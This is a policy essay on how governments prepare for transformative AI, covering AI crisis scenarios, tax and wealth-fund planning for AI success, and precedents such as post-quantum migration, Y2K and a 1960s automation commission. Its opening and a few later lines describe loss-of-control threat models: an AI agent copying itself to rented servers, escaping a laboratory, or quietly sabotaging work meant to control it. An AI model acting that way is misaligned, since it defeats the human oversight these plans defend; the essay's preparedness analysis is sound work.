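An AI entry would need several scenarios too. Officials who planned only for an agent that copies itself to rented servers might be badly prepared for a system that stays where it is and quietly sabotages the work meant to control it, as in the government's Take-Off scenario.

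### Testing what the government can do

The government now uses its National Capabilities Assessment to test how well the state can respond to emergencies, an approach that depends less on guessing the next one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of Britain's response capabilities, and that for the first time a "red team" looked for weaknesses in it. Officials can test a capability without agreeing on how likely they are to need it, so the assessment partly remedies the register's problems.

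Mengesha and colleagues argue that the assessment is currently the only British way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the register treats AI as a chronic risk. But they say the assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios to test the government's capabilities against. An assessor might find that the government is good at restoring electricity without asking whether it could find and disconnect an AI agent.

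They built 28 scenarios to show how this could work, covering loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. They then rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of the biological and cyber crises without special preparation, but did much worse on loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking any one could make the whole response fail.

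The results are tentative because the team did the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice, and it treats the numbers as illustrative. Still, the difference between cyber attacks and loss of control makes sense, since governments have spent decades building cyber defences.

### Why politicians neglect rare disasters

Politicians may neglect rare disasters because they don't expect to be in office when one happens. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, told the Lords committee that any particular major risk is unlikely to occur during one government's term. If it doesn't occur, voters may regard the preparations as a waste. A committee member later complained that British planners rarely thought beyond two years (Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023)).

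This is informed opinion. Short terms in office cannot be the whole explanation, because British governments have also produced the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which Hilton praises for adapting to different rates of sea-level rise. But floods are familiar, and ministers know which officials are responsible for managing them.

There is better evidence that problems arise when no one is responsible. When the Lords committee reported in 2021, the Cabinet Office secretariat had no power to audit other departments' emergency plans. The government had suspended its ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards in July 2019, about six months before COVID-19 reached Britain. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out which capabilities the government would need across departments. The prime minister's new Cabinet committee on AI could do this.

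Fear of alarming people is a less convincing explanation. The British government has published a scenario in which AI could threaten human existence and a pandemic scenario in which half the population falls ill, and it would probably have withheld both if it were very afraid of causing alarm. The Lords committee did find too much secrecy, and suspected that fear of criticism was one cause. It also found no evidence that informing the public about risks leads to panic.

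Doubt about forecasts probably matters more. Some civil servants told Hilton that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could describe a concrete, imminent risk. Few officials can do that, because experts disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

But governments do not apply this standard consistently. Boyd and Wilson, citing Kohler's review, report that Swiss officials put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The officials kept the storm in the assessment despite this roughly 21-fold drop. Uncertainty about the probability of an AI emergency is not, on its own, a good reason to leave it out.

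### General resilience, or a separate plan for AI?

There is also a respectable argument for deliberately leaving out specific AI scenarios. The Lords committee favoured "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with many kinds of shock, over trying to forecast each one. Different disasters often have the same consequences, such as power cuts, empty shops and overcrowded hospitals. A longer list can also make priorities harder to set. The 2026 register has 95 risks. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, complained that the 2020 edition had already grown to 38 and was not much of a guide to where to spend money.

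A similar case for AI is that even if capabilities improve quickly, people and organisations may take years to change how they work, which would give general improvements in resilience time to take effect. This argument is most convincing for job losses, which depend on businesses adopting AI. It is less convincing for an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory. Institutions that change slowly will also respond slowly to an escape, which is a reason to settle legal powers early.

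General resilience also leaves out some things that only an AI emergency would require. A backup generator helps a hospital through a power cut whatever the cause, but responding to a loss of control could also require someone with the authority to make a data centre disconnect a customer. The Lords committee wanted most planning to focus on common consequences, but it allowed for this problem with a short additional list of risks that were exceptionally serious or needed specialised plans. Loss of control probably belongs on that list.

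## Do governments plan for the case where AI succeeds, and if not, why?

Governments set targets for economic growth and AI use, but they seldom write down what they would do if AI met or far exceeded those targets. South Korea is a partial exception. In December 2026 its parliament approved a fund for extra tax revenue from the AI chip boom, though the money had already started to arrive.

If AI succeeded, a government would have to decide how to replace taxes on wages, who should own the gains, how much to rely on foreign suppliers, and how to look after workers and public services. The British, American and Chinese AI plans all promise a lot, so they are a reasonable test of whether governments have thought about these decisions.

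Britain's claim is easier to quantify than the American plan's reference to an industrial revolution or China's 2030 target for the use of AI. The British government supported its Action Plan with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Ten years at that upper rate would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. ResearchConnect's *Policy* gives the value as an average of up to £47 billion a year, and the OECD summary adds that the gains could come gradually.

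| If AI succeeds, what about... | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue? | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Ownership of the gains? | National champions | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Foreign suppliers? | Become an "AI maker" | Export American technology | Support Chinese chips |
| Work? | Training | Research hub, retraining | Assess risks to jobs |
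| Public services? | Use AI widely | Use AI widely | Use AI widely |

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* only partly addresses ownership. It calls for "true national champions" in important parts of the AI industry so that the country benefits economically. The UK could tax a British champion's profits more easily than those of a company in California, but the plan does not appear to include a fallback in case no champion emerges.

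All three governments treat public services as a customer for AI, but their plans don't seem to address how to pay for hospitals and schools if wages shrank.

### How output can rise while tax revenue falls

Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then raises output to 110, but wages fall to 55, and 25 of the 55 in profits goes untaxed to foreign owners.

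| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Wages | 60 | 55 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 18 | 16.5 |
| Profits | 40 | 55 |
| Profits going untaxed abroad | 0 | 25 |
| Tax on the remaining profits (20%) | 8 | 6 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 22.5 |

Output has grown by 10%, less than the British plan's upper estimate implies over a decade, but tax revenue has fallen by about 13%. After the payments abroad, residents' total income before tax has also fallen, from 100 to 85.

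Revenue falls mainly because profits leave, and less because income shifts from wages to profits. If the government could tax all 55 of the profits, revenue would be 27.5, slightly more than before. Revenue drops below its old level once more than 7.5 of the profits escape. If none escaped, it would drop below that level only if wages fell below 40.

The numbers are invented and don't describe a real country, but companies do shift profits this way. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, notes that multinationals can transfer software and other digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that tax havens will remain common unless countries cooperate.

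*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result for the United States. In the harshest of its four scenarios, 6% of workers are permanently out of work and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital. Even then, federal debt after thirty years is 49% of GDP lower than it would otherwise be. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if the same households received part of the gains as wages, because the US government taxes labour more heavily than capital.

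This is a counterexample to the idea that a shift towards profits must ruin a government's finances, but it has two large qualifications. Dynan and colleagues leave out effects on other countries and international flows of money, and many of the foreign owners in the example would live in the United States. Most of the improvement depends on government spending growing more slowly than the economy. In their mildest scenario, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 percentage points by which debt falls, and higher revenue for only 2. They warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let most kinds of spending keep up with the economy.

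A country that buys its AI from abroad could tax sales instead of profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as wages lose importance. The country could tax households' use of AI through its existing sales taxes, even if the seller books its profits in a tax haven. This would not capture everything, since foreign owners will presumably spend most of the 25 in their own countries.

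Taxing AI companies more broadly can reduce output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a levy on digital companies that causes the supply of AI to shrink. The levy still raises money, but 5–25% less than it would if the supply did not shrink, and output settles at about 78% of its untaxed level. This is only one model, but a finance ministry would want to run a similar calculation before it needed the money.

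### Why success goes unplanned

No government appears to have explained its silence about what happens if AI succeeds, so the reasons have to be inferred from what officials and campaigners do. They may see success as the end of the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this attitude even among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, either people fail to align AI and lose control for good, or they succeed and use AI to solve everything else.

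South Korea's chip boom is a reason to doubt this. Tax revenue has risen sharply, yet household income after inflation was 2.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and retail sales fell 4.2% in October alone (Kim, 2026, *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*). A chip boom is different from AI that replaces workers, and employment among young Koreans had been falling for four years. But a country can gain a lot from AI while many households get poorer, much as they do in the British government's Transformation Economy scenario.

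The way governments organise risk planning is also part of the reason. Officials who compile risk registers look for deaths, damage and disruption, and a profitable industry causes none of these when it first succeeds. This explains why AI's success is missing from risk registers, but not why it is missing from other government plans, because finance ministries are responsible for forecasting revenue. The Congressional Budget Office already includes an effect from AI in its budget projections for the US Congress, and South Korea's budget ministry defined what counts as a windfall.

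A third explanation is that people who promote a policy do not like to advertise its side effects. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that few people write out a detailed scenario in which their own AI policy succeeds because doing so might expose uncomfortable problems, and that doing it for a rival's policy is a lot of work for little gain. A ministry trying to attract investors has a similar reason to avoid the exercise. Yet OpenAI, which has as much to gain from enthusiasm about AI as any ministry, proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg. Promoters may be more willing to discuss side effects once voters start complaining about them.

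Sharing out gains also creates political conflict. When South Korea's government proposed its fund, the opposition wanted to use the money to repay debt instead. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) describes how business and labour were already arguing by June about how far the state should reach into company profits. Still, parliaments argue about distribution every time they pass a budget, and the Korean parties did reach a deal. The idea may not be unpopular, either. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports a poll in which nearly seven in ten Americans backed a compulsory transfer from AI companies.

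Many officials may not believe the promises. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while the British plan gives a figure of up to 1.5 points a year for Britain. History supports the sceptics, since output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite many new technologies.

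But if ministers doubt a growth figure, they should not use it to sell a plan. They could also prepare at little cost. Dynan and colleagues suggest a law under which the government would start buying shares for the public only if capital's share of national income passed a set level, so if the sceptics are right, it would never buy any. Doubt of this kind, together with the fight over distribution, probably explains more than the other reasons, because it affects the finance ministries that could make a plan.

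Finally, some people expect later wealth or better AI to solve whatever problems remain. Written government statements of this view are hard to find, but it would fit, as an unstated assumption, with strategies that cover growth at length with very little on what comes after.

### Which problems could wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, take seriously the idea that governments could wait. If superintelligence arrives and does what people want, it should be better than today's officials at designing taxes or treaties, so a government could avoid many bad guesses by leaving those problems until later.

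They give three reasons why this won't work for everything: some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them, some opportunities close early, and what people do now can affect when decision-makers start using superintelligent advice and how they use it.

Job losses are probably a problem of the first kind, since AI can replace many clerks long before it can redesign a welfare state. Ownership looks like an opportunity that closes. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof that the gains go to capital could rule out some policies, because the owners would have become more powerful by then. Finance ministries can leave other questions for later, such as how to tax AGI systems that own and use most resources themselves. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the best tax on those systems' capital would equal the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% a year.

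The argument for acting early depends partly on how fast things would move. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a standard model from growth economics, in which technology improves at the rate

α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, reflects the fact that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the results. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects the fact that new ideas get harder to find. With research effort growing at 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

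Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort, followed by growth of 40% a year, which multiplies effort by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative forecast is a ten-million-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers, enough for more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

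The model assumes that AI can substitute for human researchers, but a clinical trial takes time no matter how capable the researchers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such bottlenecks would slow things down, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. At that pace, the world would change as much in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law as it normally does in twenty.

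If AI improves much more slowly, governments will have longer to act. But they will also wait longer for superintelligent advisers, so slow progress is a weak reason to leave the hard problems to those advisers.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it and rival powers stay at peace long enough to make that possible. The most detailed attempt to describe such a future is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

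In *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. AI companies have to make all their research public, which lets other governments check what they are doing and dozens of companies catch up. According to the announcement, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the deal delays it by ten years. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains. World output and the average person's wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

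No economy has come close to growing 200-fold in ten years, which would take growth of about 70% a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the group overly optimistic on this point but "not crazy", and thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. That seems right, because the treaty's purpose is to avoid a disaster and the dividend would be worth having even if output only doubled.

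Plan A's political assumptions are harder to accept. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its members give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The members put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years at about 48%. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. One reader of the announcement wondered why an American president would not just take over the AI companies, since they are so unpopular.

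Séb Krier, another critic, thinks the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replies that he misrepresented the proposal and that the opposite is true. Friedman's objection is more serious for a government, because a British or Indian minister can't sign a treaty on behalf of Washington and Beijing. Such a minister could use Plan A mainly as an example of how to follow a policy through year by year.

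### Wealth funds and dividends

Governments could share the gains from AI in several ways. A public wealth fund would own shares on everyone's behalf. Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares directly, while a universal basic income would pay everyone regular cash. Epoch AI finds that owning shares, directly or through a fund, gives citizens more control than receiving a payment.

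Giving everyone cash is also expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

Owning shares has an advantage over taxing profits, because companies try to keep their tax bills down but want to pay their shareholders. In the tax example, 25 in profits went untaxed to foreign owners. If the government had held a fifth of those owners' shares, it would have received 5, raising its total revenue from 22.5 to 27.5. This leaves out the price of the shares, which could be high if investors already expected AI to succeed.

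Senator Bernie Sanders's bill avoids that cost by requiring AI companies to hand over half their equity. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and give the government voting shares and board seats. The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, objects that this is very different from Norway's fund, which invests oil revenue, or Canada's pension fund, which invests workers' and employers' contributions.

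A dividend can also be a poor substitute for a wage, because it may vary too much from year to year for a family to rely on it for rent. The bill cites as a model the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. The fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,312 in 2023.

The idea of public stakes in AI companies has support beyond the left. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that senior officials were considering such stakes in leading AI companies. Donald Trump said he was interested in making the American public partners in them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that nationalising AI would bring companies and the state too close together and could lead to mass surveillance. No law or programme seems to have followed.

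An American fund would also do nothing for people in other countries who lose their jobs to American AI. Byrne, a British MP, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend, which would help poorer countries most but would need the consent of the countries where the AI companies are based.

South Korea has adopted something close to a plan for AI's success. Its Future Fund will start in 2027 with about 201.5 trillion won ($152 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). Most of this is "windfall revenue", which the government defines as tax receipts above their long-term trend because of a structural change or a large economic swing. This definition works rather like a trigger, since it determines which money goes into the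 fund. In August the government had expected at least 100 trillion won, according to Jun's *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (2026), so even a government in the middle of a boom can struggle to predict the boom's size.

The fund will pay for new industries, regional development, education and help for young people, but it does not give citizens a share or a regular payment. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the government may adjust the fund's spending by up to 20% without asking parliament. The government had wanted 30%.

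The leader of the ruling party has since proposed a cash "K-Bonus" from the extra revenue. Some analysts think the fund could provide each recipient with about 150,000 won ($114). Kim quotes a budget researcher who says the 20% rule covers only existing programmes, so parliament would have to pass a supplementary budget first. The opposition calls the bonus vote-buying and says it would push up prices while the central bank is raising interest rates.

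South Korea could create the fund because it sells the chips that AI companies need, and two large firms account for much of the extra tax. A country that mainly buys AI from abroad might never see such a windfall, even if its own businesses used AI very successfully.

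## How did governments plan for earlier disruptive technologies?

South Korea created its fund after the chip money had begun to arrive. Governments have sometimes prepared for a big change much earlier, and their progress depended less on good forecasts than on whether somebody had a deadline and the authority to meet it. The United States and Britain have set dates for replacing encryption that no known quantum computer can break yet. Governments and companies fixed most of the year 2000 computer problem in time. An American commission on automation forecast the next decade fairly well in 1966, but its proposals had little effect. Norway, now the standard example of how to save a windfall, made the first deposit in its oil fund 27 years after it found oil.

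### The origins of scenario planning

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, began writing scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, when the US Air Force paid for most of RAND's research. He asked how a war might start, what each side would do next and how many people would survive. Many people at the time assumed that such a war would end civilisation, which left little to plan for. Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) tabulates outcomes ranging from 2 million American deaths and one year of economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a century of recovery. Shelters and food stocks are worth having if those outcomes are different.

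The figures were guesses. Critics also feared that describing a survivable war in such detail would make leaders more willing to fight one, and the mathematician James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". No one can say whether Kahn's scenarios helped, because the war did not happen and Congress never paid for the huge shelter programme he wanted.

The oil company Shell took up the method in the late 1960s. Its planners, led by Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, noticed that some Arab exporters already earned more from oil than they could usefully spend, while demand in rich countries kept growing. Those exporters had good reason to leave oil in the ground and let the price rise. In 1972 the planners presented Shell's managers with scenarios that included a sudden jump in the oil price. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the official price of Gulf crude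 had risen from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel.

The scenarios may have helped Shell react faster than its competitors, as business writers often claim, but the evidence is mostly what Shell's own planners wrote afterwards, notably two articles by Wack in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. James Akins, the State Department's oil expert, published a warning similar to Shell's in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973, six months before the embargo, but American drivers still had to queue for petrol that winter.

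Singapore's defence ministry borrowed Shell's scenario planning methods in the 1980s, and in 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister. In one of its first national scenarios, "Hotel Singapore", citizens treated the country as a convenient place to stay and felt little loyalty to it. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, officials decided that scenarios written every few years were too slow to catch sudden shocks, so they added a programme to search continuously for early signs of trouble. Singapore has kept this up for three decades, which few governments have managed. But it is also rich, small and well run, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to scenarios.

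Experiments on scenario planning have had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that it made people less likely to change a decision when the options were only reworded. But in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, reports that experts who worked through detailed scenarios rated too many of them as likely, so that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The British AI scenarios partly avoid this problem by giving no probabilities. Overall, there is some evidence that scenarios change how people think but very little that they lead to better results, so a government that adopts them is relying largely on common sense and Shell's reputation.

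### Quantum computers and today's encryption

When somebody pays a bill online, public-key cryptography protects the payment. The bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key to unlock it. To work out the private key from the public one, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles, could solve such problems efficiently. Longer keys would not help much against such a machine, so everyone who relies on public-key cryptography needs new methods, known as post-quantum cryptography.

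The threat was therefore clear long before anyone could say when it would arrive. In August 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks and protects codes, announced plans to move to quantum-resistant cryptography. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, the cryptographer Schneier (2015) estimated that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, but he later added that he no longer stood by that estimate and would defer to the NSA. Either way, he wanted everyone to switch within about a decade.

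Engineers have since lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break common encryption. In 2012 researchers thought that breaking a common type of key, RSA-2048, would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. That fifty-fold drop in seven years is a good reason not to rely on a single forecast date. In March 2026, Babbush and Neven reported in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies, may also take a smaller machine than people had thought.

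### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, worked out a simple way to decide when to start. It needs three numbers:

- x, the number of years the data must stay secret
- y, the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption
- z, the number of years until somebody has a machine that can break it

An organisation is safe from quantum computers only if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to change its encryption, add up to less than the years until a quantum computer can break its current encryption. The years of secrecy count because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) gives the example of an organisation that needs five years of secrecy and expects the computer in 15, so it has less than ten years to finish the change.

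Suppose that a health ministry must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 15. The first two periods add up to 18 years, so the ministry is three years late even if it starts today. If it switches all its systems at the end of year 8, the records it sent in the first five years will no longer need to be secret when the computer arrives, but those it sent in years 6 to 8 still will.

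| Year the ministry sends the record | Must stay secret until | Is it still secret when it needs to be? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 11 | Yes |
| 5 | Year 15 | Only just |
| 7 | Year 17 | No, exposed for 2 years |
| 8 | Year 18 | No, exposed for 3 years |

To protect everything, the ministry would have to finish in under five years. It could also upgrade its most sensitive systems first, as most official plans advise.

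The ministry only needs to know whether z is safely above 18, so people with very different forecasts can agree on what to do, as long as they agree on how long the work takes. An official who believed Schneier's old estimate of 30 to 40 years could have waited at least another 12 years. One who thought there was a fair chance of a machine within 18 years should have started at once.

The inequality is less demanding for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. A spy gains nothing by storing an old login and forging it years later, so x is close to zero and the main requirement is to finish the change before the machine arrives. This is probably one reason the American deadline for signatures is a year later than the one for secret messages.

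### The American and British deadlines

In 2022 President Biden set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035 (NSTAC, 2024). The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated the cost for federal agencies at $7.1 billion, excluding military and intelligence systems.

President Trump brought the work forward in June 2026 with an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). It requires the government's most valuable and sensitive systems outside national security to use the new methods to set up secret communications by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031. Every agency had 30 days to appoint an official to run its migration. The budget office and the National Cyber Director lead the effort. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes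 the federal standards, published advice on which systems agencies should move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

Britain has chosen a slower timetable. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* (March 2025) is guidance and does not bind companies.

| Deadline | United States | Britain |
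|---|---|---|
| 2027 | New national security purchases must be quantum-resistant from 1 January | |
| 2028 | | Find the systems that need upgrading and write a plan |
| 2030 | Most valuable federal systems protect secret messages | |
| 2031 | The same systems protect digital signatures | Finish the most urgent upgrades |
| 2035 | | Finish everything |

The January 2027 date comes from older NSA rules, described in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Companies have set their own dates, such as 2029 in Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*.

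The American plan comes closest in this field to the five-part contingency plan described at the beginning. It has a scenario, named officials, actions and annual reports to the president on the national security systems. It uses calendar dates as its trigger, because it will be too late to protect old messages once anyone sees the machine working. Funding is the weak part, because the order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations" and Congress could still leave the agencies with a deadline and no budget.

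### An unexpected test in December 2026

In the past week the plan has proved useful against a danger it was not designed for. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December American security agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. There is no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's new standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now intend to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

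For the affected systems, z may be much smaller than forecasts of quantum computing implied, for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. The agencies were lucky that the same remedy works for both dangers. They also benefited from having already started the work, since an agency that has listed where it uses encryption can replace it sooner, whatever the reason.

Moving early is also risky because the replacement may have its own faults. On 30 November Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures that two of NIST's main new standards use. The CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group still expects researchers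 to improve the attack. It advises continuing the migration, combining methods that use different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can swap methods quickly.

In response to the American warning, the British centre urged organisations to act, but in line with its existing dates (NCSC). Keeping those dates is defensible if the new weaknesses are hard to exploit, but looks riskier if other AI developers find them too. The two companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

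### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a pension system could subtract 65 from 99 and correctly find that somebody born in 1965 was 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get an age of minus 65. People knew when the failures would come but not exactly which systems would fail, and any engineer could look for the fault by setting a test computer's clock forward.

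Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, had warned in print about the year 2000 problem by 1971. Most managers ignored it for two decades because they expected to replace the software before 2000, and repairs would have cost money without adding anything customers could see. The work became urgent only in the mid-1990s. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate it in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, and chose John Koskinen, a former budget official, to lead it.

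Koskinen had few formal powers, but agencies had to report their progress every quarter, and Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman, graded them publicly. Congress also passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about their faults. Britain set up Action 2000 to push businesses and essential services to prepare. The United States and Russia were worried about their missile warning systems, so Russian officers spent the New Year in Colorado watching the same screens as their American colleagues, under a plan agreed in advance for the two countries to reassure each other during a computer failure. No two governments are known to have made a similar agreement for AI.

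The night passed with little disruption. An American spy satellite system could not process images for a few days, apparently because of the repair work. The worst known harm was discovered later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the money spent on preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's national output. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and had few serious failures. Small firms that had ignored the warnings also mostly survived. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that organisations could have left many minor systems alone and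 repaired them if they failed.

The comparison with Italy is only limited evidence that the Y2K repairs were unnecessary. Countries that started late used software that American and British engineers had already corrected, and many depended less on old custom-built systems. Testing also found many real faults in banks, power companies and hospitals before they could do harm. The repairs to essential systems were probably good value, but a fair amount of the other work probably was not. Managers who had to sign a statement that every machine was safe had little reason to skip even minor equipment such as office printers.

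Nobody can fully settle the dispute, because nobody can know what would have happened in 2000 without the repairs. This precedent is awkward for a minister who wants to prepare for AI, because if the plan works, people may later think the danger was exaggerated.

### The American commission on automation

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that computers and automatic machines would cause mass unemployment. The jobless rate had reached 7% in 1961. In March 1964 academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that machines were breaking the link between work and income, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone. That August Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

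Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther, and the IBM head Thomas Watson Jr. They reported in February 1966.

The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It found that technological change had sped up, but not beyond the economy's ability to create work. Output per hour had grown by about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2% a year since 1947, which cut the time it takes to double from 35 years to 22. Faster growth in output per hour causes unemployment only if spending fails to keep up. If output per hour rises by 3% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, the economy has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. The commission blamed the unemployment of the late 1950s on governments that had let demand grow too slowly.

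The commission expected some people to lose out even in a growing economy, particularly older workers and those with little schooling, so it proposed that the government act as an employer of last resort. It wanted to begin with 500,000 public jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, at a cost of about $2 billion a year. It also recommended a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which people who earn less than a set amount receive money from the tax office instead of paying tax. Its other proposals included 14 years of free education and a national computer system for matching people with jobs.

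The forecast was quite accurate. American unemployment was below 4% from 1966 to 1969, and when it rose sharply in the mid-1970s, the main causes were expensive oil and a recession. But Congress adopted few of the proposals, at least in the form the commission had suggested.

Timing was the largest reason. Unemployment had fallen from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% by 1966, so the problem that had frightened Congress seemed to be going away on its own. The Vietnam War was taking money and attention, and economists had begun to worry more about inflation. The commission was also temporary. After it reported, its members went back to their universities, unions and companies, and no department was responsible for carrying out the whole programme. The commission's union members had complained in the report that it lacked urgency.

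Politicians later revived some of the ideas under other names. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate did not. A federal programme of public jobs employed more than 700,000 people at its peak in 1978, and President Reagan later ended it.

More of this planning might have survived if it had included a trigger. If Congress had passed a law in 1966 to start the first 500,000 jobs whenever unemployment passed 7%, the law would have cost almost nothing in the late 1960s and would have taken effect in the recession of 1974–75, when the rate reached 9%. Automation did not cause that recession, but the jobs would still have been available to people who had lost theirs. Representative Casar's 2026 bill takes a similar approach, with a tax that rises with unemployment.

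### Norway's oil

Norway planned for its oil windfall. Oil is a natural resource, not a technology, but the case is worth including because few governments have planned for a windfall of any kind.

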